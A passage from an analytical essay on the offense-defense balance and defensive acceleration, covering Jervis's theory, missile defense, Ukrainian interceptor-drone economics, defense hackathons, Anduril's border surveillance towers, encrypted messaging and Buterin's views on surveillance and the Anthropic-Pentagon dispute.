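Much of that work goes back to a 1978 article on the security dilemma by the political scientist Robert Jervis. He defined offense as having the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. He divided this into questions of money and timing.

The cost question is how much a country must spend on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. If it needs less than a dollar, an arms race tends to die down, because each side can restore its security with a smaller purchase than the one that alarmed it. The timing question is whether a country does better by striking first or by waiting. If striking first pays off, a frightened government may start a war it never wanted. A weapon can make defense cheaper and still increase the advantage of striking first.

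Later scholars have mostly still defined the offense-defense balance in terms of cost. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces. At a ratio of three, an attacker needs $3 million of forces to overcome $1 million of defenses.

Jervis also considered whether outsiders can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. If they can, a country can protect itself without alarming its neighbors. He combined this question with whether attack or defense has the advantage to describe four possible worlds.

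| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons look alike | The most dangerous world: peaceful countries buy the same arms as aggressors | Countries still alarm one another, but all may be able to feel secure |
| Weapons look different | Aggression is possible, but others get some warning | The most stable world |

Diplomats between the world wars tried to sort weapons into offensive and defensive types and mostly failed. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga joked that a weapon's type depended on which end of it you were looking at. The British foreign secretary, John Simon, replied that some weapons were clearly offensive or defensive, even if others were hard to classify.

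Jervis largely agreed with Simon. He thought the purest defensive weapon was one that keeps an enemy out but cannot enter the enemy's land, such as a fort, a fixed gun or a warning system. Mobile equipment is harder to classify. Antiaircraft missiles look defensive because they can't be used until the other side's planes arrive, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defenses to protect its troops. Even forts can help an aggressor. In 1936 Germany's foreign minister expected that new fortifications in the west would keep France out, and that the countries of Central Europe would then change their foreign policies.

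A small shift toward defense may not be an improvement either. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a strong advantage, as in Buterin's mountains, because a small arsenal is enough to deter an attack. They do worst in the middle range, where deterrence requires a large arsenal and the wars that still break out are large. When attack is very easy, war is likely but tends to be shorter and less destructive. In this model, a product that moves the balance only partway toward strong defense could leave both sides worse off.

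### What happens when both sides spend more

Investors fund equipment that both attackers and defenders can buy. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when spending on both sides grows together. Its models suggest that, for ground invasions and some cyberattacks, this growth helps the attacker at first and the defender later. A country that can afford to wall off only half its border gets little protection, because an invader can go around the wall. Walling off the whole border gives it far more than twice the protection. The paper mentions the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that stopped short of the Belgian border partly because of the cost.

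Their model of cyberattacks shows the pattern in numbers. A system contains N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random, and the attacker can use only those that the defender missed:

expected usable flaws = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) ÷ N

If the system has ten flaws and each side finds one, the attacker can expect 0.9 usable flaws. If each finds five, the number rises to 2.5. If each finds all ten, it drops to zero. This supports Buterin's hope that good software will eventually leave attackers little to exploit, though they may have more to exploit before then.

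Missiles seem to follow a different pattern. Suppose an attacker launches A missiles at a ship and the defender fires D interceptors, spread evenly. P is the chance that an interceptor hits its target, and Q is the chance that a missile nobody stops hits the ship:

expected hits = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D ÷ A)

If we assume, for illustration, that P is one half, Q is 1, and there are two interceptors for every missile, a quarter of the missiles get through, or 2.5 out of 10 and 25 out of 100. If both sides double their forces, the damage doubles. The defender could avoid this only by filling the sky with interceptors, and Garfinkel and Dafoe doubted that this would work because the interceptors would get in one another's way.

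They were more hopeful about drones, which can hover, coordinate closely and take on several attackers in turn. A large enough swarm might form something like a wall. They called this "plausible but far from certain", and in 2019 attacks by armed swarms were still speculative.

### Missile defense and the first strike

Clifford imagined an early, happy ending for Jacobsen's book about nuclear war. That ending would require a shield that almost never fails, since even one nuclear warhead can destroy much of a city. *The Golden Dome Proposal* (Lamb, 2026), a physicist's lecture on the missile shield proposed by the Trump administration, lists eight American missile defense programs since the 1950s. Most were never fully deployed, and none proved effective in battle. The lack of success in battle is weaker evidence than it sounds, because nobody has attacked the United States with long-range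 nuclear missiles, but it does mean that a government would be relying on a system it had never used against a real attack.

An imperfect shield may also make war more likely. In a hypothetical case, two rivals have 1,000 missiles each, and one has a shield that can stop 100. If the other launches everything, 900 missiles get through and the shield hardly matters. But if the shield's owner strikes first and destroys 900 missiles on the ground, it can stop the remaining 100. The shield is therefore most useful when its owner strikes first. The rival can work this out, and in a crisis it may launch before it loses its missiles.

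For this reason Jervis reversed the usual labels for nuclear forces. A system that protects cities can count as offensive because it frees its owner from the fear of retaliation. A system that protects missiles kept for retaliation counts as defensive. The American and Soviet governments accepted similar reasoning in the ABM Treaty of 1972, which restricted missile defenses. The US Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Golden Dome* (2025). The United States withdrew three decades later.

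According to NIPP (2025), an American defense policy institute, the US historically chose to stay vulnerable to Russia and China so as not to push them into an arms race or a first strike. The Atlantic Council objects to Golden Dome on the same grounds, warning that a comprehensive shield would probably undermine stability. Bermant (2026), in *Why Missile Defense Now Raises the Risk of War*, is more worried about how a shield affects its owner's behavior. He argues that leaders who feel invulnerable take more risks, and cites recent conflict in the Middle East as evidence.

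Supporters of missile defense have two main replies. One is that the first-strike scenario is far-fetched. *Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls it hard to imagine that Russia or China would launch a massive nuclear attack because the United States had decided to build a shield. That seems right about the decision to build, but the objection is mainly about a later crisis in which both sides already expect war. CSIS also accepts that the two countries may develop weapons to get around the shield. Russia has already done so. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin announced new nuclear weapons designed to counter American defenses. There is therefore better evidence for an arms race than for a first strike.

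The other reply is that the old reasoning depended on there being only two nuclear rivals, and there are now three. Peters (2026), in *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World*, argues that any two of them could combine against the third and gain the advantage in a first strike, so staying vulnerable no longer keeps a country safe. This is a serious point, but Peters's subtitle pairs missile defense with "offensive strike options", and rivals have most reason to fear a country that has both.

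A more modest shield avoids much of the problem. An article in Small Wars Journal proposes that the three powers agree on limited defenses against accidental launches and small attacks, while each keeps enough secure weapons to retaliate. Clifford's claim is most convincing for attacks of that size. He did not say what size he had in mind, and the defense he called a "free lunch" could be expensive if it had to stop a full Russian arsenal.

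Some defenses make a first strike less tempting. Matt Cronin of Andreessen's venture firm wants counter-drone systems around American bases, which he says had more than 350 drone incursions in a year. Cronin (2025), in *To Prevent the Next Pearl Harbor, America Must Invest in Drone Defenses*, points out that nuclear bombers parked in the open are easy targets. An enemy who thinks it can destroy them cheaply may be more willing to attack first. By Jervis's reasoning, counter-drone systems there are a good defensive purchase because they protect the means of retaliation rather than the cities. But Cronin also wants the United States to dominate drone manufacturing in order to "project power", so his plan would also pay for offensive drones.

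### The price of stopping a drone

The case for defense is stronger with Russia's Shahed drones, which fly long distances and explode on their targets. Ukraine used to stop many of them with missiles that cost far more than the drones. Air Force Times' *Novel interceptor drones bend air defense economics in Ukraine's favor* (2026) put a missile for the American Patriot system at over $3 million and a Shahed at as little as $35,000. At those prices, even a missile that hits costs about 86 times as much as the drone it destroys.

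Ukrainian companies now make small drones that chase Shaheds and destroy them. Air Force Times gives a price of $3,000 to $5,000 each. Since some miss, the cost of each success is higher:

cost per drone destroyed = price of an interceptor ÷ chance of a hit

Estimates of how often interceptor drones hit their targets vary. Wild Hornets, which makes the Sting interceptor, reports hit rates of 80 to 90 percent, according to DroneXL's *Ukraine's 5th Assault Brigade Trades $2,000 Sting Drones For $50,000 Russian Shaheds* (2026). President Volodymyr Zelenskyy gave an average of 68 percent, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine started 2026 with record anti-Shahed drone production*.

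Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, gave the least favorable figures for interceptors. He said they flew about 6,300 sorties in February 2026 and destroyed more than 1,500 drones, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Over 70% of Russian attack drones in Kyiv downed by interceptor drones* (2026). That is about one drone destroyed for every four sorties.

| Basis for the hit rate | Chance of a hit | Cost per drone destroyed at $3,000 | Cost per drone destroyed at $5,000 |
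|---|---|---|---|
| Wild Hornets (midpoint assumed) | 85% | $3,500 | $5,900 |
| Zelenskyy | 68% | $4,400 | $7,400 |
| Syrskyi's sorties (one interceptor used up per flight assumed) | 24% | $12,600 | $21,000 |

Even the worst result, $21,000, is well below the lowest cost estimate for a Shahed and less than a hundredth of the price of a Patriot missile. At $5,000 each, interceptors would have to miss about six times out of seven before shooting down a $35,000 Shahed cost more than the Shahed itself. Other estimates put the Shahed at up to $50,000 or even above $100,000, which would increase the defender's advantage.

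The calculation leaves out radars, crews and training, which could add a lot to the defender's costs. Syrskyi's total also includes various types of drones, some of them probably much cheaper than a Shahed. But the calculation leaves out the value of the target too, and a defender might sensibly spend more than $35,000 to save a power station.

A low hit rate also means sending more interceptors. If each one has an independent 68 percent chance of hitting, two per Shahed are enough to stop about 90 percent of them, while at 24 percent it takes nine. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian P1-Sun drones intercept more than 3,000 Shahed-type drones* (2026) reports an official's claim that interceptors let Ukraine stop up to 90 percent of Shahed-type drones. That could be true even if each interceptor's chance of hitting is much lower.

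By Jervis's money test, interceptors favored the defender against ordinary Shaheds in early 2026. He would probably have been cautious about how long that would last. After the 1973 war in the Middle East, $20,000 antitank missiles seemed to have beaten tanks worth half a million dollars. Further study cast so much doubt on the missiles' apparent success that he declined to say which side the new weapons favored.

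### How Russia adapted

In Ukraine, the defenders' lead lasted a few months. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) tracked launches and interceptions over the year. In one week of May, Russia launched 2,500 drones, and Ukraine shot down a high share of them. Russian attacks then declined noticeably. But Russia was already preparing jet-powered drones. It launched about 350 of them in June and 1,500 in July, and the share that Ukraine stopped began to fall.

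Russia's new jet-powered drones fly at up to 650 kilometers an hour, according to NV's *Mass-producing affordable drone interceptors is Ukraine's next major hurdle* (2026). A Ukrainian member of parliament told NV that designing an interceptor to match them was possible, but making it cheaply in large numbers was harder. Mukhina's *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save* (2026) reported that stopping one of the drones in October cost between $2,000 and $4 million, depending on the weapon. The attacker also pays more, since the new drones lack the low cost that was the earlier model's main advantage, according to Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no 'antidote' to Russia's new jet-powered drones* (2026).

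The share of jet drones that Ukraine shoots down has since partly recovered. It was 55 percent in late September, according to *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026), which also reports Zelenskyy's statement that Russia planned to spend $12 billion on more jet drones and similar weapons. By the last week of November it was 77 percent, compared with 91 percent for slower drones (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*). These rates cover every means of defense, including aircraft, so they can't be used directly in the formula for interceptor drones.

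A high interception rate can still allow a lot of damage. In that week, 255 jet drones got past the defenses, compared with about 70 slower drones. As in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of missiles, an attacker who launches twice as many drones gets twice as many through if the interception rate stays the same. The wall of defensive drones that Garfinkel and Dafoe hoped for has not appeared yet, at least against jet drones.

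Ukraine does far worse against ballistic missiles, which are much faster still. It stopped 30 percent of them in February, according to the German foundation KAS. NV's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026) reports that from September to November Ukraine stopped 26 ballistic and hypersonic missiles, about 8 percent of the number one research group estimated Russia had launched.

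The main cause seems to be a shortage of missiles rather than poor accuracy. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reported that Lockheed Martin made about 600 of the most advanced Patriot missiles in a year, while Ukraine used about 700 in four winter months. By November the Pentagon was also holding back about 60 Patriot missiles, including some that European countries had already paid for.

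The two defenses differ in who controls them as well as in price. The United States has to approve every transfer of a Patriot missile, even from a European stockpile. Private companies created four of the five most effective interceptor drones, according to the official quoted by Ukrainska Pravda. For a country under attack, having several suppliers of its own is close to the "localized authority" that Buterin wanted for physical security. It makes Ukraine less dependent on a stronger country, though it doesn't give ordinary Ukrainians control over the weapons.

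### A Ukrainian case for d/acc

*The Shield Must Be Cheaper Than the Sword*, an August 2026 essay in ZN.UA, recommends Buterin's idea as a basis for Ukraine's law on artificial intelligence. A government working group was drafting the law to match European Union rules. The essay objects that the EU wrote those rules for systems that choose music or sort job applications, while Ukrainian AI guides drones onto trucks 100 kilometers behind the front.

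It compares Buterin with nine leading figures in AI, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The nine disagree about where AI should take the world, the author writes, but only Buterin questions who should decide. His distrust of whoever is strongest is easy to understand in a country that has spent years waiting for its allies to decide how far it may fire their weapons.

The essay is the clearest example of someone applying defensive acceleration to a country at war. Its hypothetical interceptor costs a few thousand dollars and destroys a million-dollar missile, but real interceptor drones mostly destroy other drones worth tens of thousands. The million-dollar missile is usually the one Ukraine would otherwise have fired at the drone. The essay's argument still holds because the interceptor costs less than its target, but the difference is smaller than in the essay's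 example.

The author raises four caveats:

- Someone has to decide which technologies are defensive. If officials do it, the state gains the power that Buterin fears, and if the market does it, profit decides.
- Buterin's emergency brake on the world's computing power would be about as centralized as a tool can get, and someone would have to hold it.
- Whether something is defensive depends on how people use it. The program that steers an interceptor onto a Shahed is the same one that guides a strike drone onto a column of vehicles.
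- A loose community promotes d/acc, and a community cannot sign treaties or answer for the results.

Buterin's plan to divide control among three international bodies partly addresses the caveat about the emergency brake. His answer to the caveat about shared software, which the author considers the most important, is weaker. An interceptor needs a target in the air, and its price and range limit its other uses. But an engineer can copy its recognition program, which has none of these limits, into another drone at almost no cost.

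The author concludes that the law should regulate use rather than technology, but also recommends that Ukrainian law distinguish technologies by whether they shift the balance toward attack or defense. Both approaches could be partly right, since a legislator could classify a complete interceptor by what it does best and regulate how the software is used. The essay doesn't explain how to combine them. The author also calls for legal limits on state surveillance and for state funding of defensive digital tools as public goods.

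The essay also recounts Buterin's support for Ukraine. Minutes after Russia announced its invasion on 24 February 2022, he called it a crime against the Ukrainian and Russian peoples and said that Ethereum was neutral but he was not. That autumn he went to Kyiv and met Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister of digital transformation. Fedorov said that cryptocurrency had paid for the first drones and a large share of the ammunition. Buterin replied that this had been the blockchain community's first opportunity "to make a real difference".

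He was evidently willing to see his own community's technology used to pay for weapons in a war of self-defense, so it is hard to read his later doubts about military technology as pacifism. But the visit took place a year before he proposed d/acc, and he can believe a country deserves help without regarding every weapon it buys as defensive.

### Mine clearing next to deep strikes

Engineers supporting Ukraine build both kinds of product, often at the same event. In early 2025 the Estonian group Darkstar brought 230 people from 16 countries to a hackathon two hours from the Russian border, with Ukrainian soldiers as mentors. Resilience Media's *Dispatches From* (2025) described some of the 32 projects. Two teams built vehicles to clear mines, which contaminate an estimated 23 percent of Ukraine's land. Others worked on detecting drones or protecting undersea cables, including a team that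 hoped to cut the price of an underwater drone from $1 million to about $100,000.

Another team wanted to help drones that strike deep inside Russia report whether they had hit their targets. One group tracked military equipment on a blockchain to expose corruption. One device kept a drone's explosives from going off until the drone was a safe distance from the soldiers who launched it. This protects the soldiers but also makes an attack drone easier to use.

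The organizers did not present all this as purely protective. Ragnar Sass of Darkstar told the audience that "to win we cannot look past lethal technologies". He was speaking about a country resisting an invasion, so he was giving a defensive reason for any products that were not themselves defensive.

The European Defense Tech Hub, which grew out of the Munich hackathon that Entrepreneurs First helped run, has a similar mixture of projects. It has held 35 hackathons with more than 400 teams, about 40 of which became companies, according to Tech.eu's *The hackathon that became Europe's defence startup ecosystem*. The first event produced 34 projects, ranging from air defense to mine clearing. Later events have covered battlefield medicine and counter-drone work, as well as target recognition.

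Zero Industries, one of the best-known companies to come out of the series, helps drones navigate when an enemy jams satellite signals. Its system compares camera images with a map, which could keep an interceptor or a medical delivery on course, but also a bomber.

The hub's cofounder Benjamin Wolba had been through Entrepreneurs First. He got the idea from a defense hackathon in El Segundo in February 2024. This was probably the El Segundo event that Entrepreneurs First cohosted, in which case the accelerator was doing military work three months before Clifford announced def/acc.

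Charles Eberly von Szecsey, who chairs Oedipus, a firm that invests in technology for national security, thinks the industry should drop the protective language. In *Killing is the core function of 'defense technology'*, Eberly von Szecsey (2025) wrote that "we hide behind the word 'defence' because it sounds cleaner". He described a meeting in Brussels where a NATO official asked the head of a Ukrainian drone company whether his technology killed people, and the man asked in reply whether that wasn't the point of NATO.

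Eberly von Szecsey exaggerates when he writes that every line of code in the field serves to kill, since mine-clearing robots and warning systems do not. But he is more open than most about the reasoning behind the weapons. He thinks free nations need the power to impose their will on those who threaten them, and he trusts them to use it well, whereas Buterin designed d/acc so that people would not have to rely on that trust.

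### Which products pass

The case that a military product favors defense is strongest for passive protection. A concrete shelter around a transformer cannot attack anyone, and an enemy who captures it gains little. Strong fortifications might still make a government bolder, as they did Germany in 1936, but so might any other effective protection.

Mine-clearing equipment can serve both defense and attack. The ZN.UA essay lists the mine plow among defensive technologies, and a robot that clears a field for farmers protects people, but an advancing army needs the same equipment to get through the other side's minefields. So much Ukrainian land is contaminated that the civilian use is likely to matter for decades. A company selling to farmers and local governments there would therefore count as defensive, while one selling to an army preparing an offensive might not.

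Detection products mostly make defense easier than attack, because people need warning before they can do anything else to protect themselves. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Sends Hundreds of Drones and Missiles at Ukraine a Day* describes radars, sensors and software as the first layer of Ukraine's air defense. A microphone that detects drone engines is of little use to an attacker, but a long-range radar can also help an air force plan a raid, and a government can use some sensors to watch its own people.

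Interceptor drones make defense easier than attack against slow drones, where prices clearly favor the defender. It is too early to say whether they do so against jet drones. Interceptors can also protect an advancing army, as Egyptian air defenses did in 1973, but they are more useful to whoever is under attack because they need an incoming target. This assessment applies to the complete product, not its software, so a company that starts with interceptors and later licenses its recognition program to makers of strike drones has a weaker claim to favoring defense.

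Whether software for navigation, target recognition or drone coordination, such as Mutable Tactics' product, makes defense easier than attack depends almost entirely on how it is used. For missile defense, the answer depends on what the system guards and how large an attack it can stop. A battery that protects Kyiv from Russia's conventional missiles saves lives without threatening Russia's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, but a shield over a whole nuclear power might threaten its rivals' ability to retaliate.

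Judged as products, drones and missiles for deep strikes do not make defense easier than attack, even when a country uses them in self-defense. KAS expects strikes on Russian missile factories to be decisive for the air war, and with so few Patriot missiles arriving, Ukraine may have no better way to protect its cities. This fits Jervis's argument that where attack has a large advantage, even a peaceful country will want offensive weapons. A Ukrainian drone that destroys a missile factory may save people in Kyiv whom no interceptor could have protected, but an invader could use the same drone against a factory in Kyiv.

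## State customers, border surveillance and privacy

A sensor tower cannot invade a neighboring country, so by Jervis's reasoning it is about as defensive as equipment gets. But Buterin also wanted protective technology to avoid giving more power to a central authority. The tower may fail that condition, because its owner can use it to watch the people who live nearby. Four questions help to test a product against it:

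- Who controls the system?
- Who can inspect it?
- Whose data does it collect?
- Can citizens use it without the state's permission?

This list follows from Buterin's aims, though he did not draw it up. Control and permission relate to decentralization, inspection to his preference for open technology, and data to privacy.

Hardly any weapon does well on all four questions. An army controls its Patriot batteries, keeps their workings secret and does not lend them to citizens. But a Patriot radar detects aircraft and missiles, so its data tells the army almost nothing about the people being protected. When the state owns both air defense and domestic surveillance systems, the question about data is the best way to distinguish them.

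### Anduril's border towers

Anduril's Sentry is a tower with cameras and radar. Software called Lattice analyzes their data and alerts an agent when it finds something of interest. The main American buyer is US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which awarded Anduril a $363 million contract in December 2025, according to Defense Daily's *CBP Awards Anduril $363 Million For Extended Range Surveillance Towers*. The contract covers more than 200 long-range towers, in addition to more than 350 standard ones already in use, according to an Anduril announcement reprinted in HSToday's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection Set to Purchase 200 Extended Range Sentry*. Each long-range tower therefore costs at most $1.8 million.

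The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in June 2026 that Customs and Border Protection had 803 surveillance towers of various makes and planned to have about 2,300 by March 2034. The new ones would be long-range autonomous towers for coasts and waterways. The program had started in 2022 without an approved baseline for cost and schedule, which auditors need to tell whether a project is late or over budget.

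CBP controls the towers but depends on Anduril. Officials told GAO that some towers were using Anduril's Lattice software to combine data from separate systems, and they hoped it could replace a stalled government program. If it does, Lattice will shape what agents see along much of the border. This kind of dependence also worried Buterin, who referred to governments that "all depend on Palantir".

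Local governments have some control where they own the land. In April 2026 CBP was seeking permission to put a Sentry on a cliff in San Clemente, a Californian city of about 62,000 people. The site is 1.5 miles inland, with much of the city between it and the sea. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that opposes the towers, city officials wanted the lease to ban surveillance of residential neighborhoods, but CBP refused and offered only to set up the tower to avoid scanning them. CBP wanted to be able to keep tracking smugglers who came ashore and fled through the streets.

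CBP had a practical reason to refuse, since a smuggler could escape by reaching the first row of houses. But CBP can change a setting without asking residents, so a setting protects them much less than a contract does. In 2024 opponents of another tower in California tried to stop a local government from renewing the tower's lease. They lost narrowly, after a recall election removed two critics of the lease from office. Voters therefore had some influence on the outcome, although they may have had other reasons for the recall.

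The public has little chance to inspect the towers, but Congress's auditors have examined the rules for using them. GAO's *Law Enforcement* (2024) compared the policies for more than 20 surveillance technologies with six privacy protections, which cover what data an agency collects, what it uses the data for, whom it shares the data with, how it secures the data, how long it keeps the data, and who checks that staff follow the rules. GAO counted a protection if a policy mentioned it at all. Even by this lenient standard, CBP's policies for surveillance towers covered none of the six, according to EFF. CBP's policy for ordinary body-worn cameras covered all of them.

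CBP replied that it publishes privacy assessments for its technologies. GAO objected that a public document may leave out sensitive details, and that agents need instructions they can follow at work. CBP agreed to correct its policies and estimated it would finish by November 2025. GAO is keeping the recommendation open until it can confirm what the agency has done. The Department of Homeland Security, CBP's parent department, also asked GAO to drop two recommendations about bias because the department had sent layoff notices to staff of its civil rights office. GAO declined, partly because the law requires the department to have a civil rights officer.

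Anduril and CBP describe the data differently. Anduril (2019) told the campaign group Privacy International that the border version of Lattice was a way to watch remote areas, that it collected radar data and images but no sound, and that it was "not designed to identify specific individuals". According to CBP's privacy analysis, which EFF quotes, a tower can tell a person from an animal or a vehicle without human help and then send agents the location and pictures. CBP may delete the images after 30 days, but it wrote that records used to train the software "should not be deleted".

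Both descriptions could be accurate. A picture of someone on a path at night records a place and time but no name, though CBP can add the name from other sources. According to procurement documents obtained by 404 Media, tower data should "enrich" the agency's existing information systems. San Clemente is also a populated area. EFF warns that the larger network will cover school playgrounds and backyards, where almost everyone the cameras record will have nothing to do with smuggling.

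Citizens cannot use the towers or opt out of being in view. A Sentry therefore does badly on all four questions, though Congress and local landowners limit CBP's control a little. It is also debatable whether the towers are "defensive". CBP said it wanted the San Clemente tower mainly to watch for boats carrying migrants. Someone who regards unauthorized migration as a threat will see that as protection, while someone who regards the passengers as refugees may question which side is the attacker.

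None of this makes the tower an example of defensive acceleration. Anduril advertises "autonomous situational awareness", and the border products described here come from its dealings with CBP, not from anyone promoting d/acc or def/acc. The organizers' definitions discussed earlier don't mention border control, and neither the demo-day companies nor Gitcoin's map includes a border product. An investor or accelerator may have used the label for one elsewhere, but this evidence doesn't show a drift toward border surveillance.

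### An encrypted messenger

Signal, a free messaging app, works in nearly the opposite way. It encrypts each message on the sender's phone, and only the recipient's phone has the key to decrypt it. The nonprofit that runs the servers cannot read the messages it passes along. Outsiders can check how this works because the code is public.

| Question | Sentry tower | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls it? | CBP, using Anduril's software | Users hold the keys, and a nonprofit runs the servers |
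| Who can inspect it? | CBP and Anduril, with some access for auditors | Anyone who can read the code |
| Whose data does it collect? | That of anyone in view | Its users' phone numbers and a few account details |
| Can citizens use it without permission? | No | Yes, unless the state blocks it |

Signal is not fully decentralized, because one organization runs its servers and users need a phone number to register. Session, which is on Gitcoin's map, requires no phone number and spreads messages across many servers. Signal's design still gives its operator much less power than CBP has over a surveillance tower, since an official who seized the servers would find almost no messages to read.

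New Lines Magazine describes how Iranian activists organized on messaging apps before an election while someone ran a large, secret surveillance operation inside the country. Encryption protects a message as it travels between two phones, but spyware on either phone can still read it. A government can also cut off the internet, which stops the apps from working.

Signal also protects people who do harm. A smuggler can use it to arrange a landing at San Clemente, and the police cannot read the messages in transit. Supporters of privacy tools have to accept some of this, just as supporters of the tower have to accept that it will record children playing. Police can still seize a suspect's phone or question a witness, but those methods take more work per person, which is roughly what defenders of privacy want.

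Buterin's own example of such a tool is Freedom Tool, made by Rarimo, a company in Kyiv. In a discussion with the economics writer Noah Smith, reported in CryptoSlate's *Buterin argues for blockchain as defense against ‘efficiency’ of Authoritarian regimes*, he recommended it as a way for Russians to express political views despite surveillance. It uses zero-knowledge proofs to let people show that they are Russian citizens and vote in online polls without revealing their names. But dissidents must prove their citizenship with a passport issued by the government they oppose, so anyone whose passport has been refused or canceled may be unable to take part.

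Some threats can be detected without giving up privacy. Buterin opened his January 2025 essay with an imagined pandemic in 2042, in which thousands of people's air sensors report where a virus is present and an assistant on each person's own device uses the reports to recommend safe places. Zero-knowledge proofs and differential privacy, which adds random noise so that nobody can pick out one person's data, make it hard to use the readings for anything else. Residents of San Clemente would instead have to trust CBP to limit what it does with the images, though photographs are also much harder to make anonymous than air readings.

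### Buterin's statements of February 2026

Buterin returned to surveillance on 18 February 2026, when he recommended a post on X about its effects in Iran. He complained that people who care about freedom call surveillance "dystopian" and use the word as a "semantic stop sign" that ends the discussion before anyone has explained the harm. According to Live Bitcoin News (2026), he argued that surveillance moves power from individuals to the state, and that a government that can see everything could stay in office indefinitely with the help of a small group of loyalists who have weapons and technology.

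He referred to *The Dictator's Handbook*, in which two political scientists argue that rulers look after the supporters they need to keep power. The fewer supporters they need, the less reason they have to treat everyone else well. Surveillance extends Buterin's earlier argument about armies of robots, since it would also help a ruler find opponents before they could organize.

He also criticized democracies. According to Live Bitcoin News, he said that Iran, Russia and China concentrate on deep control at home, while American and Israeli technology companies conduct shallower surveillance worldwide. He considered both serious threats. Besides privacy tools, he wanted everyone to have a basic internet connection of about one megabit per second that no state could control. That is slow by current standards but enough for text messages, so Signal could keep working during an internet shutdown.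 In an essay on privacy summarized by ForkLog, he had already argued that whoever controls information holds power.

Later in February, Buterin sided with Anthropic in a dispute with the Pentagon over military AI. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until a Friday to allow broad military access and threatened to designate it a "supply chain risk" if it refused. The government normally reserves that label for companies tied to foreign adversaries. DL News reported that Buterin wrote it would "significantly increase" his opinion of Anthropic if the company held out and accepted the consequences.

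Buterin called Anthropic's position "very conservative and limited" and "not even anti-military". The description was accurate, since Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million and had until recently been the only AI company cleared for classified networks. Buterin praised the two restrictions Anthropic wanted, but this is weak evidence that he approved of everything else it did for the armed forces.

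Buterin went further, writing that in an ideal world, people working on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance would get only the open-weights models that anyone can download. Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik Backs Anthropic as Pentagon Threatens AI Takeover* reports that he did not expect this to happen but thought that getting 10 percent closer would be worthwhile. His proposal would keep the state from having better AI than its citizens, but the state would still have an advantage because it can combine the same model with police records, cameras and the power to arrest people.

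In its statement on the dispute, Anthropic pointed out, for example, that current law lets the American government buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI could combine millions of them into a picture of anyone's life. Images from border towers could be added to these records. An agency could follow the rules for each source of data and still end up with a system that its legislature never debated.

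Anthropic refused the government's terms, but xAI and OpenAI had reportedly accepted them even before the deadline. By September the Pentagon had moved 90 percent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026). A federal judge in California ruled in Anthropic's favor and called the Pentagon's treatment of the company retaliation, according to *The Claude War* (Open Magazine, 2026). A related case was still before an appeals court in Washington that September, 杨 reported for a Chinese news site in *五角大楼高官驳斥Anthropic研究员“AI消灭人类*.

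One supplier's terms of use protect citizens only as long as the government cannot easily switch to another supplier. A law covering every supplier would protect citizens better, but the same elected government that Anthropic was resisting would have to pass it.

### The case for elected governments

Some people think Buterin and Anthropic were wrong about who should decide. Will Thibeau of the Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank, is a former US Army Ranger who has also worked at Palantir. He argues that technology companies should not replace a democratically elected government's decisions with their own ethical rules. Citizens can vote out a president but not the head of Anthropic or the developers of an encrypted app. Anthropic accepted part of this argument, stating that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions.

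The recent disputes are also good evidence for this side. Congressional auditors published the failings of CBP's privacy policies, and a judge ruled against the Pentagon. San Clemente could bargain over its land, and voters elsewhere in California could replace the officials who decided on a lease. Medieval lords faced no such checks, so an elected government that owns a powerful defensive system is less dangerous than Buterin's comparison with castles might suggest.

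Elected governments also protect people from invasion. An encrypted messenger can help residents of a city warn one another about an invading army, but it cannot stop the army. If the city falls, the invader can take over the phone network, search people's phones at checkpoints and arrest anyone who has a banned app. A conquered society may lose its privacy as well as its independence, so even someone who cares only about privacy has a reason to want a capable army.

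Madeline Zimmerman, who works on defense at Palantir, developed the military part of this argument. *Yes, we still need the military* (Zimmerman, 2024) responds to two books popular in Silicon Valley, *The Sovereign Individual* and *The Network State*. The books predict that cryptocurrency and the internet will weaken nation-states by putting wealth beyond the reach of tax collectors, and that people will then move to whichever country or online community treats them best. In *The Network State*, an online community buys land around the world and eventually wins diplomatic recognition.

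Zimmerman liked the idea of new communities but doubted they could be sovereign. Countries rarely sell territory, so a network state would have to lease its land and rely on its landlord's army. Balaji Srinivasan, who wrote the book, concedes that a network state could pay an existing country to defend it. Moving away from a bad government works only if the new home can defend itself. She quoted Noah Smith's warning, written after Russia invaded Ukraine, that "what the despots can take, they will take", and that cryptocurrency will not prevent it.

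Zimmerman also disputed the claim that cheap modern weapons favor small groups. *The Sovereign Individual* cites the Stinger, a missile that one person can fire from the shoulder at an aircraft worth vastly more. She replied that states can buy far more Stingers than small groups can. She quoted Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, who thought that in a war between large numbers of autonomous machines, industrial capacity would matter more than who was defending. She had never read a prediction that Taiwan could hold off China alone, and Ukraine depended heavily on its allies despite its clever use of cheap drones.

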